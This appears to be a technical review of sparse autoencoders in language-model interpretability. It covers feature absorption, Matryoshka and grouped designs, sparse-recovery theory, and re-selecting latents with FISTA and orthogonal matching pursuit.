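On artificial data with nested features, Bussmann and colleagues found that a standard SAE absorbed the general features and a Matryoshka SAE recovered them almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard designs at the same L0 of 40, and they did better on sparse probing. Their latent directions also overlapped less, and *Tree SAE* (2026) treats such overlap as a sign of "red triangle" combinations. However, their reconstruction was slightly worse and training took modestly longer. *Attribution-Guided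 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same features from one training run to the next.

Matryoshka SAEs are also prone to hedging. Their inner levels are very narrow SAEs, so the latents there tend to include parts of the specific features they have no room for. Hedging adds a positive amount of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption adds a negative amount, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by reducing the weight of the inner levels. With one general and three specific artificial features, an inner weight of 0.25 nearly cancelled both effects. On Gemma-2-2B, they made each level's weight 0.75 times that of the next level out. This improved sparse probing and reduced splitting compared with both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low. However, heavier inner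 levels did better on a test of removing misleading correlations, and the researchers could not explain why. A single weight per level also cannot balance hedging and absorption for every pair of features.

### Orthogonality penalties and masking

Absorption makes decoder directions overlap. In the example, $g_1$ and $g_3$ have a cosine of 0.71, while $g_1$ and $g_2$ have a cosine of zero. OrtSAE, an SAE design from 2025, penalises this overlap. *C²R* (2026) criticises the penalty for being uniform, and the loss from the example supports the criticism. Merging saves $0.59\lambda$ each time both features occur, so it saves less in total when they are rarer. The benefit of having a latent for a feature also shrinks as the feature gets rarer. A penalty strong enough to stop absorption by common features may therefore outweigh the entire benefit of a rare feature's latent. It would also push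 apart features whose true directions overlap. *C²R* instead penalises patterns in the activations, and reports further gains from combining the two methods.

The penalty can prevent absorption only if it applies to the right pair of directions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) makes each latent's encoder perpendicular to the other latents' decoders. In the example, the encoder of the absorbed general latent points along $g_1-g_2$, which is already perpendicular to $g_3$, so this term alone would not affect absorption. The design also requires its top-level latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, which is closer to the Matryoshka remedy.

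Masking prevents some latents from competing during training. If the mask removes the latent for "short", the general S latent has to supply the S direction. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) scores all latents on each batch, masks out the low-scoring ones, and applies BatchTopK to the rest. On one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, scoring by total activation strength substantially reduced absorption and improved sparse probing, but modestly increased reconstruction error. Training covered only 25 million tokens, however, and on artificial data the method was unstable and reconstructed far worse than BatchTopK. The mask also removes mainly latents that fire rarely, so it could easily replace absorption with missed rare features.

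### Telling absorption from a rare-feature miss

Both problems can look the same at first: a probe detects the feature, and no obvious latent fires. The researcher can separate them by tracing where the probe's direction goes on the missed inputs. Let $v$ be that direction and $e$ the residual. Then

$$h\cdot v = b_{\text{dec}}\cdot v + \sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot v) + e\cdot v$$

In a rare-feature miss, much of what distinguishes these inputs from inputs without the feature is in the last term. In absorption, the last term is small and one specific latent supplies most of the sum. If several general latents supply it together, the cause is composition, as in the New York City example. The other signs are these:

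| | Latents near the probe direction | Missed inputs | Effect of a wider SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare feature | None | Nearly all | Fewer misses |
| Absorption | One, with gaps | Particular words or contexts | More absorption |
| Splitting | Several narrow ones | Few, if the latents are grouped | More splitting |
| Hedging | One, tilted towards correlated features | Scattered, along with false alarms | Less mixing |

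To find the absorbing latent, the researcher has to multiply its cosine with the probe by its strength, as the formula does, and then zero the latent to check that the model uses it. The cosine alone is not enough because it can be as low as 0.12.

Retraining on more examples can recover features missed because they are rare, but it is unlikely to fix absorption. More text containing "short" makes the merged latent more useful, so the S latent would probably still not fire on that word.

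## Where sparse-recovery guarantees fail for neural activations

Missing rare features and merging distinct ones are failures to learn the right dictionary. Even with the right dictionary, we would still need to work out which of its directions are active on each input. Compressed sensing and the theory of the lasso give conditions under which this is possible, but language-model activations probably violate most of them.

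### What the theory promises

Write the activation as

$$h = Dz + \xi$$

where the columns of $D$ are $n$ feature directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, $z$ holds their strengths, and $\xi$ is noise. With 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of a small SAE for Gemma-2-2B, infinitely many choices of $z$ give the same activation. Compressed sensing proves that, under suitable conditions and without noise, the true $z$ is the one with the smallest total strength:

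$$\min_z \sum_i |z_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Dz = h$$

If at most $k$ features are active and $D$ is random, sparse recovery works with on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions. The lasso allows for noise by minimising $\|h-Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i|z_i|$. This is the original SAE loss, except that the dictionary is fixed and a solver finds the best feature strengths $z$ for each input separately.

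These guarantees require exact sparsity, a known dictionary whose directions overlap little, active features that are not too weak, and small noise that is independent of the features. An SAE has to learn its dictionary from the activations, so the guarantees don't rule out dictionary misses. Shi and colleagues treat identifying the directions as a separate problem that good reconstruction does not solve. Violating the other requirements mainly causes encoding misses, which can occur even when the dictionary is right.

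### Coherence

The coherence of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its directions:

$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j} |\langle d_i, d_j\rangle|$$

Recovery is guaranteed for every combination of active features if their number satisfies

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right)$$

Any set of fewer than $1+1/\mu$ directions is linearly independent, because their overlaps are too small for some of them to add up to another. Two different combinations of $k$ features involve at most $2k$ directions between them, so they can't produce the same activation if $2k$ is below $1+1/\mu$. In that case, minimising the total strength also finds the right combination, though the proof is longer.

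Coherence cannot be arbitrarily low when there are more directions than dimensions. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{14{,}080}{2{,}304\times 16{,}383}} \approx 0.0193$$

The guarantee therefore covers at most 26 active features even for a perfectly spread dictionary of this size, since $\tfrac12(1+1/0.0193)$ is about 26.4. Among 16,384 random directions, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.12, which reduces the limit to 4. SAEs for Gemma-2-2B often use an L0 of 40 to 160, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated an L0 of around 200.

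Trained dictionaries are far more coherent than random ones. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports a maximum cosine between latents of 0.99 in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and 1.00 on Llama-3.1-8B. At 0.99, the guarantee holds only when a single feature is active. These cosines measure overlap between SAE latents, and the network's own features may overlap less. Training can produce near-duplicate latents, either of which can fire in place of the other.

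The coherence condition is also sufficient but not necessary, and it considers the worst possible combination of features. A less restrictive condition, restricted isometry, requires that the dictionary roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|_2^2 \le \|Dz\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|_2^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Recovery is guaranteed if $\delta$ is below $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41. As Shi and colleagues explain, coherence can certify only about $\sqrt m$ active features when there are many more directions than dimensions, while restricted isometry can certify a number nearly proportional to $m$. Suitable random dictionaries satisfy it.

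This answers the objection for random dictionaries but not for ones with near-duplicate directions. If two directions with cosine $c$ have strengths 1 and −1, then $\|z\|_2^2$ is 2 and $\|Dz\|_2^2$ is $2-2c$, so $\delta$ is at least $c$. A single pair with a cosine above 0.41 therefore breaks this version of the guarantee for any number of active features. Recovery may still succeed on most inputs, particularly those where neither direction of the pair is active.

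### The irrepresentable condition

Coherence considers directions two at a time. The irrepresentable condition asks whether the lasso will select the right directions for a particular set of active features $A$. Let $D_A$ contain their directions and $s_A$ the signs of their strengths. The condition is

$$\max_{j\notin A}\left|d_j^\top D_A (D_A^\top D_A)^{-1}s_A\right| < 1$$

The L1 penalty shrinks the strengths of the active features, so part of each feature remains in the residual. The condition requires every inactive direction to correlate less with that residual than the active directions do. Otherwise the lasso can lower its loss by activating a wrong direction.

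The three directions from the absorption example violate it. Let $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both be active with positive strength, and let their normalised sum $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ be the inactive direction. Since $D_A$ is the identity matrix, the left-hand side is

$$\frac{1\times1+1\times1}{\sqrt2} \approx 1.41 > 1$$

If only $(1,0)$ is active, the value is 0.71 and the condition holds. The condition therefore fails on exactly the inputs where absorption occurs. A smaller penalty would not help, because the merged direction has the lower total strength however small $\lambda$ is.

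Chaudhry and colleagues write that the large dictionaries used for language models necessarily violate the condition. Some combinations of features do violate it once enough features are active, but not every small active set does. Checking the condition directly for a language model's features requires knowing their true directions.

### Exact sparsity, weak features and noise

The Llama-3.1-8B experiments give some idea of how far activations are from being exactly sparse in a learned dictionary. A TopK SAE with 131,072 latents, about 128 of them active per input, explained 66% of the variance. The remaining 34% could consist of features the dictionary lacks, many weak contributions, or structure that is not a sum of directions. To reconstruct this remainder, the encoder has to use latents whose features may be absent from the input, and in a TopK SAE these can displace latents whose features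 are present.

Weak features are a separate problem. The L1 penalty silences any that are weaker than $\lambda/2$, and when directions overlap, an active feature also has to stand out from interference. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, states the requirement as

$$z_{\min} > \varepsilon_{\text{active}} + \varepsilon_{\text{inactive}}$$

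where $z_{\min}$ is the weakest active strength and the other two terms are the largest errors on active and inactive features. Only then does some threshold separate the two groups. Vompa reports that feature strengths fall off steeply in language models, more so than in vision encoders, so many active features may be too weak to pass. Chaudhry and colleagues instead assume that the average strength of every real feature stays above some minimum, arguing that a weaker one would have no effect on the output. They do not measure this, and a weak feature could still matter if later layers amplify it.

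The theory also treats noise as independent of the features. An SAE's "noise" includes every feature missing from its dictionary, so the noise depends on the text. For example, the smaller GPT-2 SAE reconstructed activations worse when the phrase "make sure" appeared. A missing feature can also activate latents with similar directions, which produces false positives as well as misses.

### Reweighting the penalty

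Statisticians have a remedy for some failures of the irrepresentable condition, called the adaptive lasso. It first estimates every strength, then solves the lasso again with a separate penalty weight for each direction:

$$w_i \propto |\hat z_i|^{-\gamma}$$

Reweighting penalizes a direction less the larger its first estimate is. In the three-direction example, the correct pair has a lower total penalty than the merged direction if $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2 < w_3$. Weights of 1, 1 and 2 satisfy this condition, while equal weights do not. But if the first stage chose the merged direction, reweighting is likely to reinforce the mistake.

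Running two stages on every token would be slow, so Chaudhry and colleagues replace the first stage with a running average of each latent's activation over the training data. They compare this average with that of the most active latents (the top 5% in the language-model runs). Training starts with equal penalties and gradually introduces the weights. The method also adds a squared penalty, $\lambda_2\|z\|_2^2$, to keep the solution from changing abruptly between similar inputs. This guarantee is weak with the $\lambda_2$ used for Llama, since the bound allows the latent strengths to change about 35 times as much as the activation.

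They tested the effect of coherence with 1,024 artificial directions in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active per input. Each direction mixed its own random vector $u_j$ with a vector $v$ shared by all:

$$d_j \propto \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\,v$$

When $\rho$ was zero, every method worked reasonably well. At $\rho = 0.9$, over 95% of TopK's latents were dead, compared with about 41% for the reweighted SAE. The table includes results on language models.

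| | L0 (approx.) | Dead, TopK | Dead, reweighted | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, $\rho=0.9$ | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Artificial, $\rho=0.9$ | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
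| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

None of these SAEs used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. TopK SAEs usually do, and it can eliminate nearly all dead latents. The comparison therefore supports the claim that coherence can cause dead latents, but not that reweighting beats TopK as normally trained. On the language models, reweighting also reconstructed worse at every L0 in the table.

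The running average also causes a problem for rare features. With the settings used for Llama, a latent that fires as strongly as the reference latents but one hundredth as often gets ten times their penalty, the maximum allowed. (The paper at one point attributes its results to a heavier penalty on highly active latents, but its formula penalizes them less.) The paper's recovery theorem does not need the irrepresentable condition, but it concerns which latents are active on average over all inputs. A latent could be active on average and still fail to fire on many inputs that contain its feature.

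### Recovery under extreme sparsity

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) analyses SAEs whose encoder and decoder share the same directions, with no bias and no L1 penalty. If the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as they do in some toy models, the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss, but the SAE can still return the wrong feature strengths.

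In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it misses the third feature and makes the strongest feature look weaker than the first. No decoder could recover the original strengths, because both sets of strengths produce exactly the same activation and the network has therefore lost the information needed to tell them apart.

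In another example, the encoder does make an error. Three features lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. An optimiser could return these lower strengths and find two of the three active features, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0 and finds only one.

Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery becomes possible as the probability that each feature is absent approaches one. Nearly every input with any active feature then has only one, so no other feature interferes with it. Their proof requires that features never overlap positively and that they occur independently. A specific feature that always occurs with a general one violates independence however rare the two are, so extreme sparsity would not prevent absorption.

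For less sparse features, they propose weighting the reconstruction error separately in each dimension of the activation:

$$\|\Gamma(h-\hat h)\|_2^2, \qquad \Gamma = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_m)$$

Dimensions that mix more features should get smaller weights, so that interference there has less influence on training. Since the amount of mixing in each dimension is unknown, the method uses variance as a guide and gives high-variance dimensions more weight. On artificial data with 200 features, this recovered the features' true strengths better when sparsity was low. On Pythia-160M, it raised the automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average across 12 layers. That score is weak evidence of better recovery, since Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAE scored almost as high as a trained one. The weights could also make the SAE miss more features that lie mainly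 in low-variance dimensions.

### Linear representation without linear readout

It is easy to assume that if a network stores features as directions, a linear encoder can read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two claims. They call the second one linear accessibility, which means that each feature has not only a direction but also a probe vector $b_i$ whose inner product with the activation is close to the feature's strength. Without noise, that inner product is

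$$\langle b_i,h\rangle = z_i\langle b_i,d_i\rangle + \sum_{j\ne i}z_j\langle b_i,d_j\rangle$$

The second term is interference from the other active features. To keep it below an error $\varepsilon$ for every combination of $k$ features, it is enough to make every unwanted inner product smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions achieve this when the number of dimensions is on the order of $k^2\log n$. Garg and colleagues prove that no linear readout can do much better:

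| | Dimensions needed for $k$ active features out of $n$ |
|---|---|
| Optimisation on each input | on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ is enough |
| One fixed linear readout | on the order of $k^2\log n$ is enough |
| One fixed linear readout, lower bound | at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ |

Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions that a linear readout needs, but only about doubles the dimensions that an optimiser needs. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to each readout does not help much. A standard SAE encoder has this form, so it can miss features that an optimiser with the same dictionary would find.

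Vompa's reply is that a network doesn't need to handle every possible combination at once. For one fixed set of active features and a random dictionary, order $k\log n$ dimensions are enough with high probability. In the noiseless case, the requirement is

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta_{\text{fail}}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{fail}}$ is the permitted probability of failure. With 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1% failure rate, this allows 19 active features. The formula is cautious, but performance does fall off quickly beyond that range. Suppose 160 features are active with strength 1, and a linear readout measures the activation along each feature's own direction. The interference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{160/2{,}304}=0.26$. A threshold of 0.5 would miss about 5 active features and produce roughly 470 false alarms. Raising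 the threshold to 1 would leave about one false alarm but miss half of the active features.

Vompa's guarantee also assumes that feature strengths are independent of feature directions. In language, related features often occur together and may have similar directions. If "Christmas" and "December", one of Vompa's examples, have similar directions, each can increase the other's readout. This helps when both features are present, but it also makes "Christmas in July" more likely to trigger a false reading of December.

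Garg and colleagues' distinction also affects how researchers measure missed features. Suppose two features have directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The probe $(1,-1)$ recovers the first feature exactly and is unaffected by the second, but its cosine with the first feature's direction is only 0.71. A researcher who required a decoder direction to have a cosine of at least 0.8 with this probe would reject the correct latent. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the probe and the feature direction are almost perpendicular, although this requires at least one of them to be long.

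### Features that are not single directions

The guarantees also assume that each feature has one direction, which is not true of feature manifolds such as the circle for days of the week. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) cites years and colours as other features that language models represent in circles. If only one latent can fire at a time, reconstructing every point on a circle to within 10% of the radius takes 32 latents. A sphere would need at least about 400. If two latents can fire together, four are enough for the circle, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes.

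As with absorption, the L1 penalty favours the larger set because one latent pointing straight at a point needs less total activation than two latents along the axes. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the true axes are not a minimum of the loss when the penalty is small and spare latents are available. The SAE then has many latents for narrow arcs and none for the whole feature. Their analysis holds the feature's strength fixed, but when strength varied in Michaud and colleagues' experiments, extra latents soon stopped helping.

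Dalili and Mahdavi's SAE design groups latents so that each group can represent a subspace. The encoder computes a vector of values for each group and keeps the groups with the longest vectors. Sparsity is counted by group, so all the latents in a chosen group can fire. An added penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. For a single isolated feature, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution puts its whole subspace in one group.

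In their comparison on layer 7 of GPT-2, which used the same data and training budget for every design, average absorption was 0.046 for the grouped SAE and 0.114 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Explained variance was almost equal, at 0.989 and 0.993. The reduction in absorption was smaller on Mistral-7B, from 24% for publicly available SAEs to 18% for a grouped SAE trained on half as many tokens. Part of the reduction may come from putting two features that often occur together in the same group, which would lower measured absorption without separating them. Researchers also have to interpret each group as a whole subspace, because the axes within it are arbitrary.

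Shi and colleagues note that the evidence for curved and multi-dimensional features does not establish how common they are. Treating features as subspaces would also not handle every possible code. For example, a network could use a single direction to count open brackets, with strength 1 for one bracket and 2 for two. One latent would fire in both cases, so recording only whether it fired would miss the difference. No linear readout along that direction could detect "exactly one open bracket" either, because it would have to be high at 1 and low at both 0 and 2. Vompa argues that more compact nonlinear codes, such as a list of the active features' index numbers, would be hard to learn by gradient descent and fragile, since a small error could change one feature into another.

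SAEs usually treat each token's activation as a separate example, but activations within a document depend on one another. A feature such as "this document is a contract" may stay active for thousands of tokens, so a million tokens from 1,000 documents provide only about 1,000 independent examples of document-level features. The network may also store information about earlier tokens for later use. Shi and colleagues use the term temporal superposition for cases where features from different times share dimensions. Each stored feature adds to the number active on the current token, even if it can't be inferred from that token.

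## Choosing active latents again with the dictionary fixed

A researcher who suspects encoding misses can keep the dictionary and solve for the latent strengths separately on each input instead of using the encoder. This recovers some of the misses. But if the dictionary's directions are wrong, it may only improve the reconstruction without finding more features.

### The amortisation gap

Training an encoder amortises inference, because the encoder learns a rule once and then applies it to any input in a single pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) studies the resulting amortisation gap, which is the difference between the best latent strengths an encoder can predict and the ones an unrestricted algorithm could find.

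They prove that an encoder with one linear layer and a nonlinearity always has such a gap if features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active together, even where compressed sensing could recover the features exactly. The gap arises because the encoder computes its $n$ weighted sums from only $m$ numbers, so the sums can vary in only $m$ independent ways. Applying a function such as ReLU to each sum separately cannot restore every combination of active features. The theorem concerns recovery across all sparse inputs, so it is compatible with older proofs that ReLU autoencoders can recover features under particular distributions.

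Vafaii and colleagues say the encoder lacks explaining away, in which evidence for one cause makes another less likely. For example, either rain or a sprinkler could explain wet grass. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the grass is no different. They prove that if a latent's direction overlaps another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum can give the exact probability that the latent's feature is present. The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, where whether a latent is active also depends on the values of the others.

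*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) similarly concludes from the L1 loss that a standard SAE can produce the optimal strengths when the best directions are perpendicular, but that in general the optimal encoder needs connections through which active latents suppress one another.

None of these results measures the size of the gap. O'Neill and colleagues measured it on artificial data, usually with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. They found that more elaborate encoders inferred the features' true strengths substantially better with little extra computation.

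### Solving for the strengths with FISTA

FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, minimises the lasso loss for one input. Its basic step, with strengths kept at zero or above and the decoder bias already subtracted from $h$, is

$$z \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; z + \eta\,[D^\top(h-Dz) - \lambda/2]\big)$$

The term $D^\top(h-Dz)$ measures how much of each direction remains in the current residual. A latent's strength rises if that amount exceeds $\lambda/2$ and falls otherwise. The step size $\eta$ can be at most one divided by the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. FISTA speeds this up by taking each step from a point slightly beyond the latest estimate, in the direction of the last change:

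$$y_t = z_t + \beta_t\,(z_t - z_{t-1})$$

where $\beta_t$ rises from zero towards one.

The first step from $z=0$ gives $\max(0,\,\eta D^\top h - \eta\lambda/2)$. This is a weighted sum plus a constant, passed through a ReLU, which is the form of an SAE encoder. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu) derives the JumpReLU and TopK encoders as single steps of the same kind of method. Later steps subtract what the other active latents already explain, which a single pass cannot do.

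The directions $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(-0.6,0.8)$ have a cosine of −0.6. If both features are present with strength 1, the activation is $(0.4, 0.8)$, and the readout along each direction is only 0.4. An encoder that used these readouts with a threshold of 0.5 would miss both features. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=0.625$, repeating the basic step raises both estimated strengths to 0.22, then 0.38, then 0.51, and they settle at 0.875. A trained encoder with only these two latents could learn weights that cancel their overlap, but with more latents than dimensions, it cannot cancel the overlap for every combination.

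The strengths settle below 1 because the L1 penalty shrinks them. To remove the shrinkage, the researcher keeps the set $A$ of active latents and refits their strengths by least squares:

$$z_A = (D_A^\top D_A)^{-1}D_A^\top h$$

In the example, refitting gives both latents a strength of 1. Refitting corrects the strengths of latents that are already active, but it never turns on a silent latent, so any that were missed stay missed. If a strength comes out negative, the researcher drops that latent and refits the rest.

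### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the active set one latent at a time. At each step, it picks the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the residual, refits the strengths of all the latents chosen so far, and recomputes the residual. It stops after $k$ latents or when the residual is small enough.

Take the activation $(1, 0.5)$ and a dictionary with $g_1=(1,0)$, $g_2=(0,1)$ and their normalised sum $g_3$. The true features are $g_1$ with strength 1 and $g_2$ with strength 0.5.

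| Step | Inner products with $g_1$, $g_2$, $g_3$ | Latent chosen | Strengths after refitting | New residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 1.06 | $g_3$ | $g_3$: 1.06 | (0.25, −0.25) |
| 2 | 0.25, −0.25, 0 | $g_1$ | $g_3$: 0.71, $g_1$: 0.5 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is perfect, but OMP has recovered only one true feature, $g_1$, and given it half its true strength. It has missed $g_2$ and added $g_3$, which is not present. Recall and precision are both 0.5. (The textbook version of OMP compares absolute values, which would leave $g_1$ and $g_2$ tied at the second step. Choosing $g_2$ would give it a strength of −0.5, which an SAE latent cannot have.)

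A TopK encoder that read along the same three directions and kept two latents would also choose $g_3$ and $g_1$. It would give them strengths of 1.06 and 1, so its reconstruction would be $(1.75, 0.75)$, with a squared error of 0.625. OMP chooses the same two latents and reduces that error to zero solely by refitting their strengths.

FISTA with a small penalty chooses the same pair, because that pair's total strength is 1.21, compared with 1.5 for the true pair. The two algorithms would disagree if $g_2$ had a strength of 0.3. OMP would correctly pick $g_1$ and then $g_2$, while FISTA would still use $g_3$. In this example, OMP finds the true pair whenever the second feature is less than about 0.41 times as strong as the first.

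### Better inference with the wrong directions

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether the encoder or the dictionary causes SAEs to miss features. They generated artificial activations using between 50 and 10,000 features, each with a strength between 0 and 1 when active, in a space with fewer dimensions than features. They left certain combinations of features out of the training data. For example, the training data might include feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, while features 1 and 3 appear together only at test time. An encoder that learned to infer feature 1 partly from signs of feature 2 will do worse on the new combination.

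They computed latent strengths from one trained SAE's dictionary in three ways: with the SAE's own encoder, with FISTA started from all zeros (a cold start), and with FISTA started from the encoder's output (a warm start). The dictionary stayed frozen in both FISTA variants. As an upper limit, they also ran FISTA with the true dictionary. They measured recovery mainly by the average correlation between true features and their matched latents.

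Neither starting point meaningfully improved recovery over the encoder. But with the true dictionary, the correlation was at least 0.95 at every size on familiar data, and a classifier trained on the resulting strengths was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations. The problem was therefore solvable, and the failure came from the SAE's dictionary, in which many directions were far from the true ones.

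It makes sense that the starting point mattered little, because with a fixed dictionary every local minimum of the lasso loss is global. Cold and warm starts that run to convergence therefore reach the same loss and usually the same strengths. A warm start saves steps, but it can't add a direction to the dictionary or correct one already there.

The team also had FISTA learn its own dictionary by alternating between solving for the strengths and updating the directions. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active, the correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples. More data did not close the gap for SAEs. But the alternating method failed on larger problems, with its correlation falling to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. At 5,000 features, its directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and it recovered features about as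 poorly as the SAEs did.

In this paper's abstract in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues claim that solving for each input substantially improves performance on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. The full text reports the opposite and describes the experiments behind that conclusion, so it is the better evidence. The "performance" in the abstract may be classification accuracy, which could improve even if individual features are recovered no better.

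Barin-Pacela and colleagues also report results on language models, but FISTA learned a new dictionary there, so these results don't test re-selection with a fixed one. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, FISTA's latents averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations. The tasks also contained no withheld combinations, so they don't show whether the advantage on new combinations carries over to language.

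### Lower error without more features

Re-selection reliably improves reconstruction. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) trained SAEs in which each latent's direction has only a few nonzero entries, to save storage. On a layer of Pythia-70M, replacing the encoder with OMP while keeping the dictionary frozen cut reconstruction error by 15 to 25% in every setting tested. Two other classical algorithms also helped, but less. Mendoza-Smith suggests that picking one latent at a time, as OMP does, works better when activations are not exactly sparse.

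The improvement also affected the language model's predictions. Mendoza-Smith replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance survived, on a scale where 0 corresponds to deleting the activation and 1 to leaving it intact:

| SAE, layer 12, 64 active latents | Encoder | OMP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 7 nonzero entries per direction | 0.828 | 0.901 |
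| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary directions, 240 latents | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 7 nonzero entries per direction | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary directions, 240 latents | 0.767 | 0.772 |

The large gains may not carry over to standard SAEs, which have separate encoder and decoder weights and a wide dictionary. The storage-saving SAEs had to use the same weights for encoding and decoding, so their encoders could not learn to compensate for overlap. The ordinary SAEs in the table had separate encoder weights and gained almost nothing, but they had far fewer latents than the activation has dimensions, so their directions did not have to overlap as much.

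*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) claims that relying less on the encoder significantly reduced problems such as absorption, splitting and dead latents. The more detailed summary by Vafaii and colleagues is less favourable. Extra optimisation steps improved reconstruction but hardly changed the probe scores of BatchTopK SAEs. Removing the encoder entirely made splitting worse in a TopK SAE on Gemma and left more latents dead in a standard SAE on Pythia. On Pythia-160M, however, some probes became more selective and interventions on latents generally worked better, so the benefit depended on the model and the task.

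These results are compatible with those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues because, as on the synthetic benchmarks, reconstruction can improve while feature recovery does not. For a given set of active latents, refitting finds the lowest possible error whether or not their directions match any feature. A better choice of latents can lower the error further by combining wrong directions more effectively. In the example with $(1, 0.5)$, the error fell from 0.625 to zero and recall stayed at one half. Probe scores may barely change because a classifier trained on the latents learns its own weight for each one, so it can already compensate for strengths that are consistently too high or too low.

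### Learning the dictionary with the selection rule

If the dictionary is the obstacle, training it with the better selection rule from the start may help. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, do this with the matching pursuit SAE, which the synthetic benchmarks included. Unlike OMP, it does not refit the strengths of earlier choices. Subtracting a general feature is meant to make a correlated or more specific one stand out in what remains.

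In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), David Chanin tested the design on Gemma-2-2B, with about 32,000 latents and 300 million training tokens. He reports that matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0, for L0 values of 85 and 265. But it did noticeably worse on sparse probing, with either one or sixteen latents, and had much more absorption. No latents died, even without an auxiliary loss. Chanin describes this as an informal test of a few SAEs, but his results agree with the benchmark on artificial data. The absorption is unsurprising, since the merged direction $g_3$ reconstructs an input with equal amounts of $g_1$ and $g_2$ in one step instead of two.

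Training is also slow, because each selection takes as much compute as a full pass through an ordinary encoder and the selections must be made one after another. Chanin's training took about 24 hours on one GPU, compared with about 2 for an ordinary SAE. Using a fixed number of selections made training more than three times as fast and slightly improved reconstruction. He recommends against matching pursuit SAEs as a first choice for interpretability work, but considers them promising for research on SAE design.

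Other combinations of inference and learning have done better. In Vafaii and colleagues' model, overlapping latents suppress one another over repeated steps. On artificial data, removing this suppression damaged the learned dictionary more when the features overlapped more. With 524,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, their model's best single latents detected concepts with 78.9% accuracy. Iterative inference alone was evidently not enough, since another model that combined it with an ordinary learning rule reached only 75.1%, below the 77.4% of a Matryoshka SAE with a one-pass encoder.

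### When re-selection is worth its cost

Re-selection makes sense when the dictionary has a latent for the missed concept but the encoder fails to activate it on some inputs that contain the concept. To check the first condition, the researcher looks for a latent that fires on clear examples of the concept and whose direction accounts for much of the difference between those examples and other inputs. To check the second, the researcher runs OMP or FISTA on held-out examples with and without the concept, keeping about as many latents active per input as the encoder does, and records whether the latent now fires.

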